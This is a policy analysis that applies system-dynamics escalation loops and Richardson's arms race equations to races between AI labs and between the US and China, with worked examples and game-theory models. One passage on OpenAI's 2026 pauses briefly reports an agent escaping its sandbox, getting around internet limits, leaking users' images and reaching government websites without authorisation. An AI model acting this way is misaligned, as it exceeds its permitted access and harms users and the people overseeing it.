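# The escalation archetype applied to AI races between labs and between nations

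## The escalation archetype and Richardson's arms race equations

The escalation archetype is a pattern from system dynamics, a field that explains change over time through feedback loops. Two parties each see the other as a threat and act to remove it. Each action makes the other party feel less safe, so it responds, and both end up with more weapons, lower prices or louder insults than either wanted. Arms races and price wars are the standard examples. Much of what people describe as an AI race, between companies or between the United States and China, follows the same pattern, although published work on AI races mostly uses game theory and seldom names the archetype.

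Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, put the idea into equations long before system dynamics existed. He began trying to describe the causes of war mathematically while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020), the economist Ron Smith compares the role of Richardson's two equations in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in the study of markets. The archetype and the equations describe the same mechanism, but the equations also give a condition under which the spiral stops by itself, which the archetype's diagram cannot represent.

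### Two balancing loops that make one reinforcing loop

System dynamics builds its explanations from two kinds of loop. A balancing loop acts to close the gap between the actual and desired state, as a thermostat does. A reinforcing loop turns a change into more change in the same direction. The management writer Peter Senge popularised a set of recurring combinations of these loops, called "archetypes", in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). But Kim (2016), in *Systems Archetypes I*, credits their development to a wider group that included Michael Goodman, Jennifer Kemeny and John Sterman.

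The Systems Thinker's *Escalation*, which takes its description from Senge's book, draws this archetype as a figure of eight made of two balancing loops, which cross at a single quantity, A's position relative to B. In the first loop, A increases its activity, and its results and relative position improve, so it feels less threatened and eases off. That improvement makes B feel more threatened. In the second loop, B increases its own activity, gets better results and pulls A's relative position back down, after which B could ease off too. But A now feels threatened again and steps up its activity, and the cycle repeats.

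Each link in one of these diagrams either passes a change on in the same direction or reverses it. A loop amplifies a change if it has an even number of reversals and counteracts it if the number is odd. Each half of the eight counteracts change because it contains one reversal. In one half, a better position for A lowers A's sense of threat, and in the other, better results for B lower A's position. The full circuit contains both reversals, so it amplifies change. The Systems Thinker's *Systems Archetypes Basics* (2016), a workbook by Daniel Kim and Virginia Anderson, shows this by "untwisting" the eight into a plain circle in which A's activity worries B, B's activity worries A, and every link passes a change on in the same direction.

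Escalation can happen even when both parties want only safety, and both can be right that the other's last move hurt them. Senge (1985) gives a Cold War example in *Systems Principles for Leadership*, where American build-ups raised the sense of national security for a while, until increased Soviet spending offset them. The pattern does not have to end badly. Kim and Anderson point out that rivals can escalate over quality or a safety record, with each raising the standard that the other has to meet.

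### How to recognise the pattern

Kim and Anderson advise starting with the central quantity, which ties each party's comfort to the other's discomfort. The rest of the diagnosis is a set of questions. Who are the parties whose actions others perceive as threats? What is under threat, and from where? What relative measure does each party use to compare itself with the other, and could that measure change? What delays distort each party's view of the other? The Systems Thinker also includes questions about the assumptions behind each response and any larger goal the parties might share. The workbook adds a question about anticipation, since parties often respond to moves the other has not yet made.

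The relative measure deserves the most attention, because parties can escalate on a measure that puts one of them at a disadvantage. In the early 1980s, Texas Instruments had a technically superior home computer but let Commodore, whose machine was much cheaper to build, make price the measure. Texas Instruments cut its own prices to compete and eventually wrote off the business, losing hundreds of millions of dollars.

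Measures can also mislead an observer. David Kreutzer's *A Microcomputer Workshop Exploring The Dynamics of Arms Races* describes an arms race model that he developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1980s with Senge, Sterman and Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics. A defence contractor who tried the model noticed that weapons wear out, so a country must keep ordering new ones just to maintain its arsenal. A "freeze" on spending therefore still lets the arsenal grow if spending is higher than replacement requires. Whether two countries are escalating can depend on whether one counts money, warheads or destructive power.

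### Richardson's equations

Let x be the level of arms of country A and y the level of country B. Richardson's model gives the rate at which each level changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country builds in response to the other's level of arms. The fatigue coefficients a and b measure how strongly a country's own level slows its further building, which Richardson attributed to the exhausting effect of the expense. The grievance terms g and h represent the building each country would do regardless of the other's level, and negative values represent lasting goodwill.

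Richardson did not fix the meaning of "level of arms". He first described x as preparedness for war, but by his 1938 letter to *Nature*, *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, he had changed this to "threats minus co-operation", so that trade, travel and correspondence between the two sides offset their weapons. Smith reports that Richardson thought the equations showed only how people would act "if they did not stop to think".

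An equilibrium is a pair of levels at which neither country changes. Setting both rates to zero gives two straight lines, and unless the lines are parallel they cross at exactly one point. Whether the countries return to that point after a disturbance depends on the coefficients. Disturbances in a linear system grow or shrink like e^(λt), and here λ must satisfy

(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl

If the product of the two fatigue coefficients, ab, is greater than the product of the two reaction coefficients, kl, both solutions for λ are negative, every disturbance dies away, and the equilibrium is stable. If ab is less than kl, one solution is positive and the levels diverge from the equilibrium exponentially. Stability here describes only the path of arms levels. Richardson thought runaway growth could lead to war, but as Smith remarks, it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

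The stability condition is harder to meet with more parties. Smith notes that among three countries, each pair can be stable while the trio is not. For example, if every country has a fatigue coefficient of 1 and a reaction coefficient of 0.6 towards each of the others, any two alone are stable, because the product of their reaction coefficients (0.36) is less than the product of their fatigue coefficients (1). With three, each country reacts to two rivals, so its combined reaction of 1.2 exceeds its fatigue and all three escalate without limit.

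### A worked example

The following example is original to this report. It uses a = b = 1 and g = h = 1, with time in years. If the countries did not react to each other, each would build up to a level of 1 and stop.

If each country reacts at half strength (k = l = 0.5), the product kl is 0.25, well below ab = 1, and both countries settle at 2. The reinforcing loop doubles the level that each would have chosen alone, without causing runaway growth. If the reaction coefficients rise to k = l = 1.2, kl becomes 1.44 and there is no positive level at which the two can settle. The table starts A at 2 and B at 0 in both cases.

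| Year | A and B when k = l = 0.5 | A and B when k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 and 0.00 | 2.00 and 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 1.17 | 2.44 and 2.22 |
| 5 | 1.92 and 1.92 | 11.3 and 11.3 |
| 10 | 1.99 and 1.99 | 39.3 and 39.3 |
| 20 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 323 and 323 |

Adding and subtracting the two equations explains both columns. With k = l = 1.2, the sum of the levels obeys d(x + y)/dt = 0.2(x + y) + 2, so both countries eventually grow at a rate of about 20 percent a year (22 percent with compounding within each year). The difference obeys d(x − y)/dt = −2.2(x − y), so any gap shrinks by almost nine tenths every year, and an observer who watched only the gap would miss the growth in both levels.

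Each side's equation can be read as a balancing loop. A's is dx/dt = (1.2y + 1) − x, where the bracket is the level A wants: 20 percent more than B has, plus a constant that hardly matters once the levels are large. A builds in proportion to the gap between what it wants and what it has, as in any balancing loop. If B stays at 10, A climbs to 13 and stops. If A then stays at 13, B climbs to 16.6 and stops, after which A climbs to 20.9. Each loop closes its own gap, but this raises the other side's target, so the total keeps growing.

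In *Thinking in Systems*, Donella Meadows describes the same decision rule in words and calls it "I'll raise you one". Each actor sets its goal slightly above the other's current state. Aiming to be ahead rather than level makes a large difference to the race. If both countries in the example wanted only parity plus their fixed grievance (k = l = 1), each would add one unit a year forever, and growth would be steady rather than exponential.

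The ratio k/a is the multiple of B's level that A aims for, and l/b is the multiple of A's level that B aims for. The race is unstable, and both levels grow without limit, when the product of these ratios exceeds 1. This can happen even if only one party wants to be ahead. If A wants to be 30 percent ahead and B is content to be 10 percent behind, the product is 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17.

One mistaken party can also drive an arms race. Kreutzer's model, which he places in Richardson's tradition, has the same core of two goal-seeking loops. In one simulation, both countries start with 100 units of arms and want only parity, but one country, X, overestimates the other's arsenal by 10 percent. That bias alone drives an arms race, because wanting parity with an inflated estimate amounts to wanting a 10 percent lead. In another run, both countries aim for 15 percent *less* than the other has, but the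 arsenals still grow because each side's biases and inaccuracies in judging its own and the other's arms outweigh the intended cut.

These cases also show a limit of the archetype. Its figure-of-eight diagram is the same for k = l = 0.5 and for k = l = 1.2. Evidence that two parties respond to each other shows that there is a loop, but identifying a runaway race also requires some idea of how strong the responses are.

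### Neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a race to a finishing line

Smith names Richardson's model and the prisoner's dilemma as the two main tools for thinking about arms races. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to arm, without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by arming, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither armed.

People often use the prisoner's dilemma and Richardson's model interchangeably, and both show that sensible conduct by each side can leave both worse off. But the prisoner's dilemma has fixed payoffs and a single choice, so it can explain why both sides arm but not why they hold ten times as many weapons a decade later. Repeating the game lets players respond to earlier moves, but the stakes of each round stay the same. Richardson's equations have no payoffs and instead describe how each side's level of arms changes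 in response to the other's. The models also differ on what happens if one side stops. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the other player arms anyway, whereas in Richardson's model a fall in B's level reduces A's building.

The word "race" causes another confusion. Smith cites the historian Joseph Maiolo's remark that athletic races have clear start and finish lines while arms races do not. In a race to a fixed line, a small lead at the finish decides the outcome permanently, and a runner close to the line has reason to sprint whatever the others are doing. In escalation, no lead is decisive, because each one only sets the other party's next target. A contest can contain both elements, and then a party may hurry more because of where it thinks the line is than because of its rival's latest move.

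### Evidence from military arms races

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War, taking the Franco-Russian and Austro-German alliances as his two parties. If the two sides have equal coefficients, adding the equations gives

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + (g + h)

so a plot of the yearly *increase* in total spending against the total itself should be a straight line. The combined defence budgets of the four powers rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913, and the yearly increase went from £5.6 million to £50.3 million. The four resulting points fell almost perfectly on a line. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson's own surprise at the fit, which he called "marvelously good", and his conclusion that foreign politics then had "a rather machine-like quality". Smith describes the wider exercise as covering 1908 to 1914, with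 Richardson taking the exponential growth in spending as support for his model. Richardson also observed that other wars had come without an arms race before them.

The plot is striking, but it has only four points, and combining the two alliances hides who responded to whom, which is the question at issue. Military Strategy Magazine argues instead that the build-up in those years was driven by the great powers' use of deterrence and armed diplomacy to intimidate or outmanoeuvre one another, and that the arms race resulted from those strategies.

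Later researchers had longer data series and better statistics, but mostly found weaker support for Richardson's equations. India and Pakistan offered the most promising case. Smith reports that their military spending in constant dollars showed a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, which then seemed to break down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Even for this pair, the Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that studies of military spending disagreed on whether there was an arms race at all. Smith concludes, as do most surveys of the literature, that there is "limited" evidence from such series for stable equations of Richardson's type.

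It is hard to judge how much this counts against Richardson, for reasons Smith acknowledges. To estimate the equations, a researcher has to choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate, a time lag and a period over which the coefficients are assumed constant, and the results are sensitive to these choices. Two countries may also get very different amounts of military capability for the same spending. A failed test may therefore reflect a fault in the model or in any of the added assumptions, while a successful one may only mean that the researcher kept searching until something fitted. The fatigue coefficient has at least three interpretations (exhaustion, speed of adjustment towards a goal, bureaucratic inertia), and all three give an equation of the same form. The model is useful for asking questions, but this flexibility makes it difficult to refute.

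Dieter Senghaas, a German peace researcher, rejected the mechanism itself. Smith quotes his view that research on the history of weapons systems shows the action-reaction scheme to be "highly dubious, if not completely false". Senghaas argued that each country arms according to the imperatives of its own armaments policy, largely regardless of its rival. Other writers have proposed specific internal causes, including interest groups, the duties of leading an alliance and the momentum of technology.

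Data often cannot show whether Senghaas or Richardson is right, because different models predict the same observations. Statisticians call this an identification problem. In the worked example, x equals y once the gap between A and B has closed, so A's rule of building 1.2y + 1 − x gives the same number as 0.2x + 1. A country with no rival, whose arms industry lobbied successfully for growth of 0.2x + 1 every year, would trace exactly the same curve. So would two countries that ignored each other and both responded to a third. Richardson's straight line for 1909 to 1913 has the same problem, since spending that drives its own growth also plots as a straight line.

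Two curves that rise together are therefore weak evidence of escalation. Better evidence would come from a change on one side that the other did not cause. Kreutzer's workshop includes such a test, in which Y's arsenal jumps by 10 percent for outside reasons and participants watch what X does. If X then builds more than it had planned, it is reacting to Y. If its plans don't change, Senghaas's explanation fits better. Real arms races seldom allow such a clean test. Countries also build against the arsenals they expect their rivals to have in five years, so a reaction can come before the change that prompts it. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) therefore treats expectations, along with identification, as an issue in estimation.

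## How competition between AI labs trades safety for speed

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Under the escalation archetype, when one lab releases a better model, the others would risk losing customers, investors and staff. They would then put more effort into their own next models, which would threaten the first lab in turn. Even when its own sales are healthy, a lab may also fear that a less careful rival will build very powerful AI first.

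Labs judge their relative position by model capability, but they have no agreed unit for it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). Delays also make comparison harder. A lab usually learns what a rival's model can do when the rival releases it, and training a competing model takes time, so the lab has to guess what that model will be up against.

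The archetype explains the labs' behaviour only if labs speed up because their rivals do, they gain some of that speed by sacrificing safety, and nothing is strong enough to stop the escalation.

### Skimping on precautions to win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that teams can trade safety for speed and models how much safety they would give up. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

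A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, cutting precautions rarely changes who wins.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose the same s, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

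s = µ/(en)

and the teams choose total safety if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams run a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams run 80 percent. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and cuts it to 60 percent for five. More teams make things worse because each one wins less often. It has less to lose from a riskier victory, while the advantage it gets from cutting a corner stays the same.

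Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and the more teams there are, the less likely the winner is to be weak. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five still raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. At µ = 5, where skill matters far more, it lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues remark that in a race that takes some time, teams would reach the equilibrium through a "ratchet effect", with each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others. They do not calculate the steps, but these are easy to work out for two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 that both begin at total safety. The first team's best reply is to drop to 0.82, and the second team's best reply to that is 0.70. The first then goes to 0.62 and the second to 0.57, and they end up at 0.5,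 where the odds of disaster are even. The spiral stops by itself because it is the stable kind of escalation Richardson described. Near the equilibrium, each team cuts its safety by about 0.6 of its rival's last cut, so the product of the two reactions is 0.36, well below 1.

The model is not evidence that real labs behave this way, because its score, c − s, assumes a trade between safety and speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical argument, also assumes this trade, though many earlier authors had defended that assumption.

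### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with no finish line in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing something like the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed v between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and may become more likely the further above it the firm gets. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

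A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit in proportion to e^(αA − βB), where α measures how much the firm gains from its own progress and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, so the risk of disaster is the main reason to slow down.

The authors compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader may pause until safety or its rival has caught up, and two firms that are level at the threshold advance with it at speed v. Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual risk. There are two cutoffs:

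lower cutoff = (1 − v)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − v)α

In one of the paper's examples α is 2, β is 1 and v is 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | What can last as an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − v to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − v)(α − β), which is 0.5 here, and both are better off racing when the hazard is below that cutoff. If a firm is certain that its rival will race, slowing down reduces its own profit growth by (1 − v)α, which is 1 here, without reducing the harm from the rival's progress, so it keeps racing until the hazard exceeds 1.

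Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace together than race, but neither wants to pace if its rival is certain to race. At the paper's hazard of 0.9 and discount rate of 3, two firms tied at the threshold get a value of 0.40 from pacing together and about 0.34 from racing, per unit of their current profit. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so one pair of firms could pace while an identical pair races.

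Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If v rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a smaller hazard is enough. Fudenberg and Koh also find that more patient firms pace more readily.

The paper's numbers are illustrative, and more realistic ones could be discouraging. Suppose a lab's own progress at full speed would double its profits every year, other things being equal, and v is still 1/2. The upper cutoff is then a hazard of 0.35 a year, or about a 29 percent annual chance of disaster. A lab that cared only about profit would keep racing at any lower risk if its rival was sure to race. The firms in the model ignore the harm a disaster does to everyone else. According to the paper, firms that gave that harm some weight would find pacing easier to sustain.

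### Safety policies that refer to rivals

Two labs have safety policies that take their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release if it could help cause severe harm. In April 2025 the company added a clause saying it "may adjust" these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

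Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. In Richardson's terms, it is a written reaction coefficient, although it applies to the level of safeguards rather than the speed of development. The conditions are meant to keep the coefficient small. But if every lab adopted the clause and stayed somewhat more protective than the least careful lab, standards could still fall as that lab's standards fell. The clause permits OpenAI to react, but it does not show that OpenAI ever did.

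Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set safety and security measures for each level of AI capability and committed the company to pause if it could not keep up, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remained in *Version 3.4*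 that July.

This is the most direct evidence that competition weakens a lab's precautions, because the lab itself gave competition as its reason for dropping a promise to pause. But this is the company's account of its own motives, and a company that dropped an expensive promise for the sake of revenue would also find it convenient to blame its competitors. Dropping the promise also doesn't show that the lab built faster.

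### Testing time and the cost of safeguards

The evidence that labs have shortened their testing is weaker. The Decoder mentions reports from around April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. If the reports are right, they are consistent with labs trading safety for speed, but better tools can also shorten reviews. That same month, OpenAI said it had built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent model improvements. To know whether the company was rushing or had become more efficient, we would need to know which tests it dropped and what those tests used to catch.

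There is better evidence for the trade in the opposite direction, where a lab adds safeguards and loses speed. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security in the environments where it trains and tests models. It reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also extended its automated monitoring, which checks a model's actions, reasoning and internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. It estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

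The 20 percent is a share of the computing that OpenAI monitors, not of its budget, so it does not measure what the company spends on safety. Finding out whether safety gets a smaller share when competition is fierce would require comparable spending figures from several labs over several years.

OpenAI also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the tool-using training runs it considered riskiest and had not covered them all. Leaving some out presumably saved compute, but the company did not attribute the decision to competition. The savings may not have lasted, since weak containment can delay a lab if something goes wrong. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winning team either succeeds or causes a disaster, so the model leaves out small accidents that set a team back.

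### Fear of accidents as a brake

Fear of accidents might slow an AI lab's development the way fatigue slows an arms buildup in Richardson's equations. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026 for this reason.

OpenAI announced the first pause in August, partly because of what Fortune (2026) described as a hack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other cause was early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's framework. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that.

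In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running AI safely. Constantin reports that the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". 凤凰网, relaying TechCrunch, describes a series of incidents before the pause. In one, an agent got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites.

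These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition always prevents labs from slowing down, because OpenAI stopped even though it believed it would lose ground. But a short pause works differently from fatigue. In the runaway example from Richardson's equations (k = l = 1.2), if A's level is cut once by 10 percent when both levels are already large, both sides end up about three months behind their old path and then keep growing as fast as before. To end the race, A's fatigue coefficient would have to rise permanently from 1 to more than 1.44.

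The lasting changes at OpenAI therefore matter more than the weeks it lost. Monitoring that uses a share of compute takes more compute as the runs get larger, which is how fatigue works. The August rules also expect staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm. In late September, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It is unclear whether all this amounts to enough fatigue. In August, Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping" (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

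A lab's incentive to slow down also depends on who an accident would harm. OpenAI's incidents damaged OpenAI, so it had reason to slow down whatever its rivals did. A catastrophe that would hit everyone gives a weaker incentive, because a lab that slows down is still exposed to the risks its rivals take. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and all players share the catastrophe, and finds that they race however large the catastrophe is. Fudenberg and Koh get a more hopeful result from a model with no winner's prize, in which the leader can reduce the risk by waiting. Even in that model, fear of catastrophe restrains only the leader, and a firm that has fallen behind keeps racing.

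Fear can also lead a lab to slow down before anything goes wrong. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new generation of models by six weeks and said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

OpenAI's pauses are close to a test of Richardson's equations that military arms races seldom allow, because one party slowed down for its own reasons. If the equations describe how labs respond to each other, the other labs should have slowed down a little too. Axios reports that Anthropic responded publicly in August that its guardrails already prevented the sort of behaviour that might require such a pause, which looks more like a lab following its own plan. But two weeks is a short time to change a training schedule, and a rival that did slow down would have had little reason to announce it.

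### Whether labs would race without rivals

Labs may also be moving fast for commercial reasons rather than in response to competitors. A lab earns more if its models improve, and it raises money by promising investors that they will, so it would have reason to hurry even if it were the only lab in the world. In Richardson's equations, this motive belongs in the grievance term or in self-reinforcing growth, not in the reaction coefficient. The identification problem recurs here because rising capability at several labs fits either explanation.

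The two models make opposite predictions about a world without rivalry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the only drawback of precautions is that a team may fall behind in the race. With no enmity, every team chooses total safety, so rivalry causes all of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, going slower also means giving up profit. If β is zero, so that a rival's progress does a firm no harm, the lower cutoff rises to meet the upper one at 1. The firms then race at any hazard below 1, including between 0.5 and 1, where pacing was possible before. The incentive to race comes entirely from α, the gain from a firm's own progress. Harm from rivals only increases what the firms gain by slowing down together.

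Real labs are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms on this point. Delay costs a lab revenue even if nobody overtakes it, and OpenAI's safeguards used compute and research time regardless of what Anthropic was doing. Labs would therefore probably still hurry somewhat even if they had no competitors.

The labs' own statements suggest that rivals add to the pressure to move fast. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post from November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that competition "drives progress" but call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They want shared limits so that cautious labs do not fall behind. If rivals did not affect a lab's pace, it would not need them to accept the same limits. Constantin points out that the post leaves open where the first limit should be and who would check that labs obey it.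 OpenAI therefore gives up little by agreeing to limits in principle. A leading company may also have a less flattering reason to want common rules. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of government intervention who say such rules could mainly protect the profits of the firms already in front.

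## Whether the United States and China are in an escalation loop

The United States and China are in an escalation loop over AI only if each government sees the other's progress as a threat, speeds up its own in response, and so makes the other feel more threatened. Both governments say they feel threatened, but it is less clear that either has sped up because of the other. Some of their most important moves are attempts to hold the other back, and Richardson's equations have no separate term for these.

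### What each government fears

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, but President Donald Trump did not. The next day, he said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs held accountable but also stressed staying ahead of China.

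Chinese officials describe a different threat, objecting less to American models than to American attempts to restrict China. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei's essay also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). American agencies had accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, and China's commerce ministry had responded by accusing the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

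These are public statements, and both governments have reasons to play up a foreign threat. Still, Trump fears losing a race that has a definite end, while Beijing fears being kept from competing, and that difference matters for the archetype.

### What China is aiming for

If the United States judges its position by who has the best model and China by how widely its economy uses AI, an American breakthrough need not make China feel that it has fallen behind. China's published policy leans towards wide use. In August 2025 its cabinet issued an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry and public services, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. A JPMorgan analysis describes China as competing on "cost, openness and distribution" (quoted in Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Global Times).

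Some Chinese companies also want the most advanced AI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's ambitions aren't necessarily the government's, but Beijing has not made the company choose between the two aims.

China's emphasis on cheap, widely used models may also result from having fewer chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent. Training a leading model takes only a fraction of a country's compute, so China can still do it. The shortage puts a tighter limit on how many people and businesses China's models can serve and how many research approaches its labs can try. If China's main aim is wide use, American chip controls therefore restrict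 what it most wants to do.

Wide use of AI may be a better aim than a lead in model quality. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, with Chinese ones a few percent behind the American frontier at about a tenth of the price. If that is right, the country that uses AI best has the advantage, and a lead of a few months in model quality matters less than Trump's remark implies.

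### Whether either side sped up because of the other

In his reply to Amodei, Trump refused to slow down, which is different from speeding up, and American labs have commercial reasons to hurry with or without China. The evidence that rivalry shaped government policy is stronger. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how Washington came to both support American AI companies and try to slow China, starting with sweeping export controls in October 2022. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

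China's clearest response is in chips. Imran Khalid (2026), in *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, points to the growing maturity of China's chipmaking equipment industry and to advanced factories that Huawei is building in Shenzhen. China wanted to make more of its own chips long before 2022, as its 2015 industrial plan shows, but the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the best foreign products. This is a response to being denied chips, though, and would have made sense even if American AI had not advanced.

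American progress can also improve Chinese AI for reasons unrelated to fear. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. Copying and fear would both appear as a positive reaction coefficient in Richardson's equations, but they have different remedies. Reassuring China would not reduce copying, whereas a slower American frontier would leave less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for the United States to slow its own companies even without a deal.

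### Holding the rival back

Export controls lower China's level of AI, or slow its growth, without raising America's. The stable example of Richardson's equations (k = l = 0.5, with both countries settling at 2) shows why this could either calm a race or inflame it. Suppose A imposes a control that cuts B's grievance term, the amount B would build regardless of A, from 1 to 0.5. B then settles at 1.33, and A, with less to react to, settles at 1.67.

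But the control may also make B react more strongly. If B's reaction coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.75, both countries return to 2. If it rises to 1, A settles at 2.5 and B at 3, so A builds more than it would have without the control and falls behind B.

The compute figures suggest that the controls had not backfired to this extent by late 2026. RAND's shares imply an American advantage of about 6 to 1 in 2025, and the research group Forethought put it at about 9 to 1 in October 2026. The two estimates may not count the same things, but neither suggests that China was catching up in compute.

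The effect on trust is clearer. The experts Qi interviewed read Amodei's call to slow down and American officials' refusal as two versions of the same plan to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Global Times chose its experts, but Amodei's essay made their reading easier to support by combining a proposal for global restraint with a request for tighter controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute.

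American policy has not simply hardened as Chinese models improved. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice in December 2026 between strict enforcement and a "transactional" approach to China. If the government is willing to trade its controls for something else, its response to Chinese progress does not follow a fixed rule.

### A simulated hegemon and rising nation

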